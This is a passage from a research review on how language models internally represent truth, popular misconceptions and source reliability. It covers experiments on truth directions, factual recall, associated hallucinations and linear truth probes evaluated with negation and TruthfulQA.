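Ravfogel and colleagues also tested LLaMA3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving its activations from the average for false sentences towards the average for true ones generally made the correct ending more likely. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they don't establish that LLaMA acquired its truth direction in this way. The researchers describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

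In these experiments, "true" means the answer that appears most often with the subject, which is the main difficulty in applying the results to common false beliefs. The network compares each statement with what it has memorised, so if most of its training text says that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the medical finding produces the mismatch. The false answers were also random, so the network never had a popular error to memorise. If a truth and a myth were about equally common, it might memorise both, and this experiment doesn't show how it would then distinguish them.

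### Truthful and untruthful personas

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues studied a case where the true and false answers both follow rules. They invented arithmetic operators, gave each one two meanings, and chose one at random as the true meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. They trained a four-layer transformer only on equations that used these operators, each beginning with a token that identified its author.

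In one version, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another version, each author was reliable about different operators. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether the model was about to give a true answer, and tested them on operators left out of the probes' training. The probes did better in the first version, where the same authors were reliable about every operator. In the second version, their results varied widely.

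The model also generalised from such groups. The researchers added authors whose equations covered only three of four operators. On the fourth, the model gave true answers for authors who had been truthful about the other three and false answers for authors who had been wrong about them. When the training text contained no group of generally reliable authors, the model tended to give false answers on the fourth operator even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training text was wrong about that operator.

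Just before the model produced an answer, other probes recovered the true answer from its activations 92% to 100% of the time and the false answer 79% to 96% of the time, whichever kind of author the equation named. They recovered the result of an unrelated operation only 24% to 48% of the time. The model therefore seems to have computed both answers and then selected the one that suited the author. If larger models treat popular errors in this way, they could give a false answer even when their activations contain the true one.

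But the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator counted as true, and they could have swapped the labels without changing the training text. The model had learned which authors agreed with each other, and a group of authors who share the same errors would look just as consistent. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the two answers were equally easy to compute, which may not hold for truths and errors in real text.

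Joshi and colleagues also looked for a truthful persona in a real model. They trained Alpaca, an early model built to follow instructions, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. Its truthfulness on the remaining questions rose from 39% to 74% according to an automated judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human raters. Training on ordinary trivia did not produce a similar gain. Because the training questions were unrelated to the test questions, they concluded that the training had activated a general persona rather than taught new facts.

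The model could also have learned a style, such as answering "no", which is often right on this test. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a clearer effect there, lowering the score to 31%. So the experiment gives better evidence for a general habit of repeating misconceptions than for one of avoiding them.

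### Do models learn which sources to trust?

A model could also use a source's record by learning more from sources that have been right before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about famous people, whose names were replaced with random aliases. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, for example, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". Separate texts identified the person behind each alias, and each text began with one of two random tags, the first used only for statements that fitted the answers and the second only for statements that didn't.

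The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, using the same tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new people better if the statements about them had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs, and it became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did even better with a tag it had never seen before, which they could not explain.

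When the tag came first in each statement, as in the main experiment, a probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced an alias. A source's track record may therefore affect how strongly a model learns a claim without leaving a label that a linear probe can find. Researchers who look for such labels could wrongly conclude that source reliability had no effect.

Larger experiments give mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that models learned faster in pretraining when each document began with its web address, but that coarse labels for quality or topic had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that more detailed labels also helped. Knowing the source clearly helps prediction, but a web address also reveals subject and style, so the gain may not come from reliability. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that asserted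 false claims and found that the documents' apparent credibility mattered less than how consistently and directly they stated the claim.

Researchers have also tested, without any training, how models treat sources named in a prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models shifted towards a predictor's answer on multiple-choice questions even when the prompt stated that the predictor was right 0% of the time. Models can evidently respond to signs of credibility and still give a claim weight merely because it appears in the prompt.

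To investigate where these preferences come from, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model favoured biographies in newspaper style over those in the style of a novel 63.9% of the time, and well-spelled texts over badly spelled ones 59.5% of the time. In another family of models, the preference for newspaper style over social media style grew with model size.

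The researchers then invented two groups of newspapers. For some people, nine plain biographies agreed with the first group for every one that agreed with the second. For other people, the only evidence was one version from each group, and the model came to favour the first group's version. The same method could undo the preference for newspapers over novels that the model had learned in pretraining. The preference disappeared when the plain biographies supported both equally, and reversed when most of them supported the novels. A source therefore gained influence by agreeing with most of the other text, whether or not that text was true.

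This could lead a model towards or away from the truth about knuckles. On that topic alone, a website that repeats the myth agrees with more of the training text than a medical journal does. But the journal also agrees with other texts about bones, drugs and anatomy, which could lead the model to favour its claim about knuckles too, much as happened with the invented newspapers. Li and colleagues tested this only where the two versions were equally common, so it is unclear whether a source's agreement with other texts on other topics could outweigh the myth's greater frequency.

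An experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that a record of accuracy can outweigh at least some contrary evidence. The first tag was right 95% of the time and the second was wrong 95% of the time. The model absorbed the first tag's occasional false statements more than the second tag's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted those false statements and supported the true ones. A model that learned to rely on medical journals in this way might accept their correction of a popular myth, but it would also be likely to accept their mistakes.

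## Are true relations stored and recalled differently from misleading associations?

When GPT-J completes "Bell Labs is owned by" with "Google", it gives a wrong answer that often appeared near the subject in its training data. Completing "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" would be correct. Researchers have looked inside models to find out whether they produce these two kinds of answer through different internal processes. The studies used invented countries, the relatives and birthdays of real people, and stereotypes about names and jobs. None tested popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so the results apply to those only by analogy.

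### Three steps of recall

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 questions each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the models answered correctly. Given "Beats Music is owned by", a model seems to proceed roughly as follows:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", they add information about the company to the activations.
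2. In the middle layers, attention heads carry the subject's information to the last word of the prompt. Information about the relation ("is owned by") gets there slightly earlier.
3. Upper layers extract the attribute that fits the relation, which here is "Apple".

The last two steps overlap because the attention heads that carry the information often do the extracting too. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

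To test the first step, they converted the subject's activations into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they instead averaged the input embeddings of the name's tokens, the figure was only 4% for GPT-2 and 12% for GPT-J. To test the second step, they blocked attention from the last word to the subject for several layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

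Enrichment adds loose associations as well as true relations. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2's list included Indonesia and Jakarta but also Thailand and Bangkok. The later steps therefore have to select from this mixture, and a wrong selection could produce an error like the one about Bell Labs.

The components involved also vary between models. Geva and colleagues traced the enrichment mainly to the MLPs in early layers, which process each token separately. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that models based on Qwen, a family of open models, store facts more in their attention components.

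### Two ways to learn the same fact

A model may be able to state a fact without being able to use it in any other way. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, argue that this happens when the model has learned only which words go together. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital famous for an animal. For example, Copperton, the capital of Andoria, is famous for its lion. They then fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on one of two kinds of text.

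The first kind stated each fact plainly in ten different wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton". The second kind conveyed it indirectly. For example, one passage gives four cities a colour each, with Copperton in green, and ends with Andoria's capital coloured in green. To predict the final word, the model has to connect the capital with Copperton. The other three cities were included to stop the model from relying on co-occurrence. They reduce the problem but don't remove it, because Copperton appears in every such passage about Andoria, while the other cities are random.

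Zhang, Li and Wu used two ratios to measure what the models had learned:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Northbridge | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Suppose a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.8 after "is" and gives Northbridge, another invented city, a probability of 0.01. The comparison ratio is 80, so the model ranks the right city well above the wrong one. But if it also gives Copperton 0.8 after "is not", the negation ratio is 1, and the model has linked the names without learning the relation the sentence states. If the probability after "is not" were 0.04, the negation ratio would be 20.

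After training on plain statements, the models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. After training on indirect text, both ratios were clearly above 1. The models also differed in how well they could use the facts, as these results for LLaMA 3 8B show:

| Type of question | Example | After plain statements | After indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
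| Multiple choice | The same, with four options | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The multiple-choice score after indirect text is weak evidence because some of that text consisted of multiple-choice questions. The gap on two-step questions is stronger evidence, and it persisted in a larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, which scored 35.0% after plain statements and 91.2% after indirect text.

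The gap was smaller with real facts. On questions about recent changes to Wikipedia, LLaMA 3 8B answered 61.3% of multi-step questions correctly after training on plain statements and 74.6% after training on indirect text, up from 27.4% before any extra training.

Zhang, Li and Wu tried to locate the new knowledge by resetting some layers to their weights from before the fine-tuning and observing which abilities disappeared. After fine-tuning on plain statements, answering direct questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while answering multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third. After fine-tuning on indirect text, both depended on the lowest third. They concluded that the middle layers store co-occurrence and the lowest third stores facts in a form the model can use. This fits the account of recall reasonably well, since early layers can add a fact to the subject's activations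 before the model processes the rest of the question.

However, an association can also form in the lower layers. When the researchers trained only the lowest third of LLaMA 3 8B on plain statements, it answered every direct question but only 40.5% of the two-step ones. Training the whole model, resetting the upper two thirds and then training again raised the two-step score from 38.8% to 51.2%. The layer in which a model stores a claim therefore doesn't reliably show whether it has learned a usable relation.

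### What a failed two-step question can mean

Nobody seems to have replicated this experiment directly, but later work on two-step questions makes the 38.8% harder to interpret. Models often fail these questions even when they can state each fact separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts in separate documents failed completely unless they could write out their reasoning. They had some success without doing so when the related facts appeared together, either in the same training document or in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that, with ordinary pretraining, this ability began to appear only in the largest runs, which had 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even then, 500 tokens of background text mostly removed the advantage over guessing.

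An experiment on small transformers suggests why. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-layer model on facts about made-up symbols and some two-step questions. The model could answer a new two-step question only if the second fact had already served as the second step of a training question, even though it could recall both facts separately. When it recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only passed it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers had to look up the second fact themselves, which they had not learned to do for facts they had only passed on.

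A model can therefore fail a two-step question without having stored the facts as mere co-occurrence. The indirect text may also have given LLaMA practice at a kind of two-step question, because to predict "green" the model has to recall Copperton without writing it down and then find its colour. Part of the gain could come from learning how to use facts rather than from storing them differently. Practice is a less obvious explanation for the change in the negation ratio.

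Better evidence for a difference between stating and using facts comes from knowledge that models acquired in ordinary pretraining. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as the continent of a city, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They taught a model the labels for some places, including Paris, without explaining the rule, then tested whether it would label Munich "crab". It could do this only by using what it had already learned about continents.

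Some relations supported this kind of learning far better than others. The best predictor of this difference was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the subject's activations before fine-tuning. Within each of 11 models, the correlation across 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It remained between 0.70 and 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the relation, how common the subjects were in pretraining text, and the numbers of subjects and answers.

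But the facts a model can build on need not be true. The correlation concerns how clearly the model groups its subjects, and a model could group them just as clearly by a false belief. In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), models that learned where someone lived made reasonable inferences about which language that person spoke. When the training data had paired places with programming languages, the models also drew unfounded conclusions, such as that a person called Raul codes in Java. The study attributes both kinds of inference to the same mechanism.

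### Errors that look like correct recall

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in text, so a model might say he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, use this example to illustrate an associated hallucination, a false statement that a model produces because of a strong association. An unassociated hallucination has no such connection to the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about a person guesses a common city.

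LLaMA-3-8B answered 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, 3,506 of them correctly. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the subject and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

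Associated errors followed much the same path as correct answers. The sorting method partly guarantees this, because it selects errors that depend on attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues therefore also disrupted the activations of the subject and the last word, neither of which they had used for sorting. These disruptions affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, and had a much weaker effect on unassociated errors.

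The activations at the last word showed a similar pattern. In the early layers, they were much alike for all questions. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of activations that point in the same direction, had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, probably because the wording of the question influenced the activations more than the person's name did.

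Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers, and tested two simpler signals as well. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last word to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last word | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
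| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Training the model to refuse gave a similar contrast. The researchers trained it to say that it didn't know on 1,000 questions where it had made one kind of error, and to keep its answers on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that type, but also 29.5% of questions that it had answered correctly before. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

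Most unassociated errors are probably guesses about people who rarely appear in the model's training data. They made up 94% of answers about the least-viewed people on Wikipedia, while associated errors made up 1%. Among the most-viewed people, associated errors made up 14%. A detector that catches unassociated errors may therefore be measuring the model's ignorance of the subject rather than the falsity of the answer. Such a detector would probably miss popular myths, which also tend to concern familiar subjects. Still, an AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations at the last word contained some information that distinguished associated errors from correct answers.

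### Planting the associations

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which errors came from associations, but Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created the associations themselves in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They wrote profiles of 20,000 invented people. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute such as birth city or employer, and otherwise the researchers chose the attribute at random. The training text contained no false statements, so any error about a new person had to come from the model's own generalisation.

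Some methods detected the model's false answers well when ρ was 0, but most, including a linear probe, performed poorly when it was 0.9. Training the models to refuse questions about unknown people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than smaller ones.

The same pattern appeared in larger models. Wang and colleagues gave trivia questions to four of them, including GPT-5, and measured how often the topics of each question and answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more the topics overlapped, the more confident and consistent the models were in their wrong answers. In the two models whose activations the researchers could inspect, most detectors did barely better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. Wikipedia overlap is only a rough measure of what a model has learned, but these findings and those from the planted associations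 make Cheang and colleagues' result more convincing.

A strong association doesn't always erase the correct answer, however. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) examined questions that models with 1 to 8 billion parameters got wrong. In a substantial fraction of these cases, the middle layers favoured the first token of the correct answer over up to eight alternatives of the same type. Strengthening that token in the final activations to the level typical of correct answers made it the top-ranked token in the majority of failures in most models. Correcting the first token was not enough to correct most of the full answers.

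The alternatives were answers to other questions about the same relation, and did not necessarily include the wrong answer the model gave. The middle layers may therefore have ranked the correct answer above most alternatives but below that wrong answer. The researchers also had to know the correct answer to look for it. Their method can show that a model has information about the truth, but not which of several candidates the model treats as true.

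### Why the two results are compatible

Zhang, Li and Wu found two kinds of storage, while Cheang and colleagues found one path for both true and false answers. The studies seem to disagree only because they use words like "association" for different things. Zhang, Li and Wu compared two ways of learning the same facts, and found that a model that had learned only co-occurrence still answered every direct question correctly. Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers with incorrect ones, and did not test whether the model could reason from either.

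A model could therefore store a truth as a mere association, or a falsehood in a form that it can use. There is evidence for the second possibility. LLaMA learned to reason from claims about Andoria and Copperton, which don't exist, and the lowest third of its layers stored those claims as readily as they might have stored real geography.

A model could store the knuckle myth in either form. Some texts state that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, while others take it for granted, as when a parent tells a child to stop or end up with bad hands. If such indirect text helps a model learn facts it can use, it could also help the model learn a myth it can use. To find out, researchers would have to test whether a model draws further conclusions from its popular errors. This question relates to the difference in connections that the argument from prediction suggested.

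### Approximating relations with linear maps

Another way to compare facts with associations is to measure how simple the computation behind them is. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace a large part of a model's computation with a single formula for each relation:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the list of activations at the subject in an intermediate layer, and o is the final list, from which the model produces its answer. The matrix W describes how small changes in s affect o, averaged over eight examples of the relation. The list b is an offset, and the number β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate the effect. If the formula works for the relation "capital", it should turn the activations for France into ones that produce "Paris".

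Hernandez and colleagues tested the formula on new subjects and counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model, a score they call faithfulness. They included only cases where the model gave the answer listed in their data. In GPT-J, faithfulness was 88% for the capitals of countries but only 7% for people's fathers and 6% for the chief executives of companies. Faithfulness therefore varies widely among true relations, and a poor linear fit does not indicate an error.

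Their data also covered stereotypes, which they call biases, such as (doctor, has gender, man). Their published faithfulness scores for GPT-J average about 48% for the 26 factual relations and about 83% for the six stereotype relations with results. On this measure, the model handles stereotypes more simply than facts.

Much of the gap probably comes from the number of possible answers. The stereotype relations had between two and eight, while people's fathers had 968, and a crude formula is more likely to pick the right answer from a short list. Relations with similar numbers of answers make a fairer comparison:

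| Relation | Kind | Possible answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark's continent | Factual | 5 | 56% |
| Athlete's sport | Factual | 5 | 76% |
| Musician's instrument | Factual | 6 | 59% |
| Religion suggested by a name | Stereotype | 5 | 80% |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | Stereotype | 8 | 92% |

The stereotypes still score higher, but two relations with 31 names each are too few for a firm conclusion. Stereotypes are also a poor substitute for common false beliefs. A model can associate doctors with men because of how people write about doctors, even if hardly anyone claims that all doctors are men.

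More recent work suggests that linearity depends on how readily a model mentions the answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for fathers. They gave the model neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and estimated which words the subject's activations favoured, without using any information about the relation. These estimates predicted which relations would have a good linear fit, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A popular error could also score well on this measure, since arthritis may be among the first things a model mentions about knuckle cracking.

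Linear maps can recover a true relation even when a model states a false one. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. The model gave the correct answer 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the linear map for that relation to the activations at the last mention of the subject, the correct answer ranked first in 54% of 11,891 prompts and in the top three in 71%.

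The model had learned the truth in training, and the falsehood appeared only in these prompts. A popular myth also appears in the training text, perhaps more often than the truth, so a map fitted to the model's usual answers about health might recover the myth.

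## Do probes for truth detect truth or common belief?

A linear map fitted to a model's usual answers would recover a popular myth if the model usually repeats it. Truth probes avoid this problem because people supply the labels, so a researcher can mark "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as false regardless of the model's answer. But researchers have mostly trained these probes on statements that nobody disputes. On these statements, a probe that detected common belief would score as well as one that detected truth.

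### Building a truth probe

The standard example comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using short statements that followed fixed patterns. One set placed cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another translated Spanish words, and a third compared numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They recorded each statement's activations at the full stop and calculated:

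θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(true | x) = σ(θ·x)

Here μ⁺ is the average of the activations for true statements, μ⁻ is the average for false ones, and x is the list of activations for a new statement. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (2, 1) for true statements and (−2, −1) for false ones. Then θ would be (4, 2), and a new statement at (1, 0) would score σ(4), or 0.98.

Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop after an experiment that swapped activations between prompts. One prompt ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the other named Toronto instead. They replaced the activations from the first prompt with those from the second, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the model's verdict changed from false to true. Swaps at the city's name and at the end of the prompt had an effect, as expected. Swaps at the end of the statement and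 its full stop also had an effect, and the model seems to gather information about the whole statement there. The largest model did this for some kinds of statement but not others.

Most earlier probes used logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates the labelled examples. If an unrelated feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression may tilt its direction away from that feature, while the difference between averages does not. In the two larger models, both methods classified statements about equally well, but their directions had different effects when Marks and Tegmark used them to change the models' behaviour.

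In that test, they added θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, subtracted it from those of true ones, and had the model label each statement true or false. An effect of 0 means no change. An effect of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally did true ones, or labeled true statements false as confidently as it normally did false ones. They computed the directions from statements about cities and their negations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction given by the difference between averages had an effect of 0.85 on false statements and 0.97 on true ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for the direction from logistic regression.

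The directions also worked as classifiers across subjects. Probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations in the two larger models.

### Negation as a control for likelihood

True statements are usually more likely to appear in text than false ones. For the Spanish translations, whether a statement was true had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the model gave it, so a probe could have scored well by detecting likely text.

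Negated statements reverse this relationship between truth and probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave France a higher probability than any other country, though that ending makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that made no factual claims. On some of the sets where likely statements tended to be false, this probe was worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones. The truth probes must therefore have detected something besides likelihood.

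The interventions are weaker evidence on this point. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on the translations, even though it classified truth poorly elsewhere. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happened because truth and likelihood are so closely correlated in the translations.

Negation also helps to separate truth from association. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and the negated statements separated along the opposite one. This would happen if those layers represented how closely the two names in a statement are associated, because "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated whether or not the sentence is negated. In later layers, the two directions became perpendicular and then lined up. The model may therefore compute associations in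 earlier layers and something more like truth in later ones.

### The confound with common belief

Negation doesn't separate truth from common belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't, so their beliefs match the truth for both statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they used only uncontroversial statements and so could not distinguish truth from common belief or from what educated people believe.

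A simple model shows how serious this is. Suppose a language model represents truth along a direction t and common belief along a perpendicular direction b, so that the activations for a statement are:

x = o·t + s·b

Here o is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 if most people believe the statement and −1 if they don't. On uncontroversial statements, o and s are always equal, so the difference between the averages is θ = 2(t + b). The score of any statement is then:

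θ·x = 2(o|t|² + s|b|²)

The table gives the scores when one signal has a squared length of 4 and the other of 1.

| Statement | True? | Believed? | Score if belief is stronger | Score if truth is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa is in Canada | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 |
| Ottawa is in Peru | No | No | −10 | −10 |
| Knuckle cracking causes arthritis | No | Yes | 6 | −6 |
| Knuckle cracking does not cause arthritis | Yes | No | −6 | 6 |

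Both probes classify the first two statements correctly, but they give opposite answers on the one about knuckles. Adding a few myths to the test hardly helps to distinguish the probes, because if 1% of the test statements are popular errors, a probe that detects only common belief still gets 99% right.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a probe to follow common belief. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small network whose truth direction depended on which answer the training text gave most often, so it would favour a myth that most of the text repeats.

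### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already raised this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt an earlier set of truth probes for LLaMA-30B, using statements about animals, companies, inventions and similar subjects. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a subject absent from their training data, but only 37% to 41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, which raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 53% to 60%.

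Marks and Tegmark partly answered this result by showing that, for their simpler statements, training probes on both a claim and its negation helped them handle other negations. The conceptual objection is harder to answer. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would have coincided with truth on their data, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these would have scored very well. Researchers can rule out some of these properties by choosing better statements, but they need correct labels, and they can label statements confidently mainly when the answer is uncontroversial.

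The labels can also reflect common belief rather than truth. One of the "scientific facts" in the original data was that humans have five senses, which is a popular simplification. Marks and Tegmark tested their probes on more varied claims, and kept only the claims on which the human labellers agreed. If all the labellers accept a myth, this method labels the myth as true. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe for common belief can outscore a probe for truth on such data.

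They also describe a forecaster who gets every share price right by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't what he believes. A probe can likewise turn information in a model's activations into correct labels that the model would not give. The information counts as the model's belief only if the model uses it.

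### Probes trained on misconceptions

Researchers need statements on which truth and common belief differ to separate the two. TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, supplies hundreds of them. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave TruthfulQA questions to 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They paired each question with a correct or incorrect answer and trained probes on the last token's activations to tell which answers were correct. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

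The probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. For four of the models, Cho and colleagues compared the probes with methods that use only the model's outputs. One method is to ask the model whether an answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". Another, semantic entropy, is to sample several answers and measure how much their meanings vary.

| Model | Asking the model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
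|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The advantage of classifying activations over asking the model disappeared on ordinary questions. In a second comparison using Qwen2-7B, asking the model gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and claims for fact-checking, while a simple classifier based on activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, asking the model scored 0.48 and the classifier scored 0.93. Cho and colleagues explain this gap by saying that models assert misconceptions confidently, so their outputs give no sign of the error.

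GPT-2 is a very small model from 2019 and probably knows little about the medical and legal questions in the test, so its AUROC of 0.80 suggests that the probe had some easier way to find the correct answers. Otherwise, this would be strong evidence that a model can internally separate truth from popular error while repeating the error.

One such way is the style of the answers, which is the weakness of TruthfulQA described earlier. A probe that learned only to prefer denials would still identify many of the correct answers.

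Cho and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A probe given only the answer's length scored 0.54, and a probe tested on reworded answers to new questions still scored 0.926. But a reworded denial is usually still a denial, and they say their study did not address negation. A high score on TruthfulQA could therefore reflect real knowledge, a preference for denials, or both, so on its own it is poor evidence that a probe has found truth.

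### Popularity with the sign reversed

A probe trained on TruthfulQA could also detect common belief and label widely believed answers false. Each false answer in this dataset is a misconception, so the popular answer is usually wrong.

In the simple model of truth and belief, o and s now have opposite signs, and the difference between the averages becomes θ = 2(t − b). An ordinary truth that everyone accepts scores 2(|t|² − |b|²). If the truth and belief signals are equally strong, this score is zero, so the probe can't separate ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods. If the belief signal is stronger, the probe does worse than chance.

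Cho and colleagues found transfer of roughly this kind. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the ordinary questions, and scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of correct and invented answers. A probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.99 there, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. They attribute this mismatch to the different structure of the two datasets, which could produce the same scores without any reversal of popularity. Nobody seems to have tested which explanation is right.

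Training probes on several datasets together raised the average score on ordinary questions to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions). Each test dataset was left out of training. The simple model also predicts this improvement, because common belief agrees with the truth on ordinary questions but conflicts with it on misconceptions, so training on both cancels some of the belief signal. But a probe should also do better on one set of ordinary questions simply because it has trained on others. The three GPT-2 models improved little and stayed between 0.50 and 0.56, which is further reason to doubt that their high scores on TruthfulQA reflected general knowledge of the truth.

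These averages cover only ordinary questions. They leave out the more informative test, which is whether a probe trained on undisputed facts would rank a true statement above a false one that more people believe.

Cho and colleagues also shifted the activations of Qwen2-7B along the TruthfulQA direction while it answered new questions. The model's error rate was 56% without a shift, 52% with a strong shift towards "correct" and 61% with an equal shift the other way. Shifts along random directions had almost no effect. The TruthfulQA direction therefore has some influence on the model's answers, but a direction that represents cautious denial rather than truth could also lower the error rate on this test.

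### How much do activations add to outputs?

If a model represents the truth but gives the popular answer, its activations should contain information that is missing from both its outputs and the wording of the question. Researchers have recently looked for such information using stricter controls and have usually found little.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on a model's activations to predict from a question alone whether the model would answer it correctly. As a control, they trained probes on another model's activations for the same question. Across Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probes on a model's own activations did not consistently perform better. Many probes for correctness may therefore measure how hard a question is for models in general.

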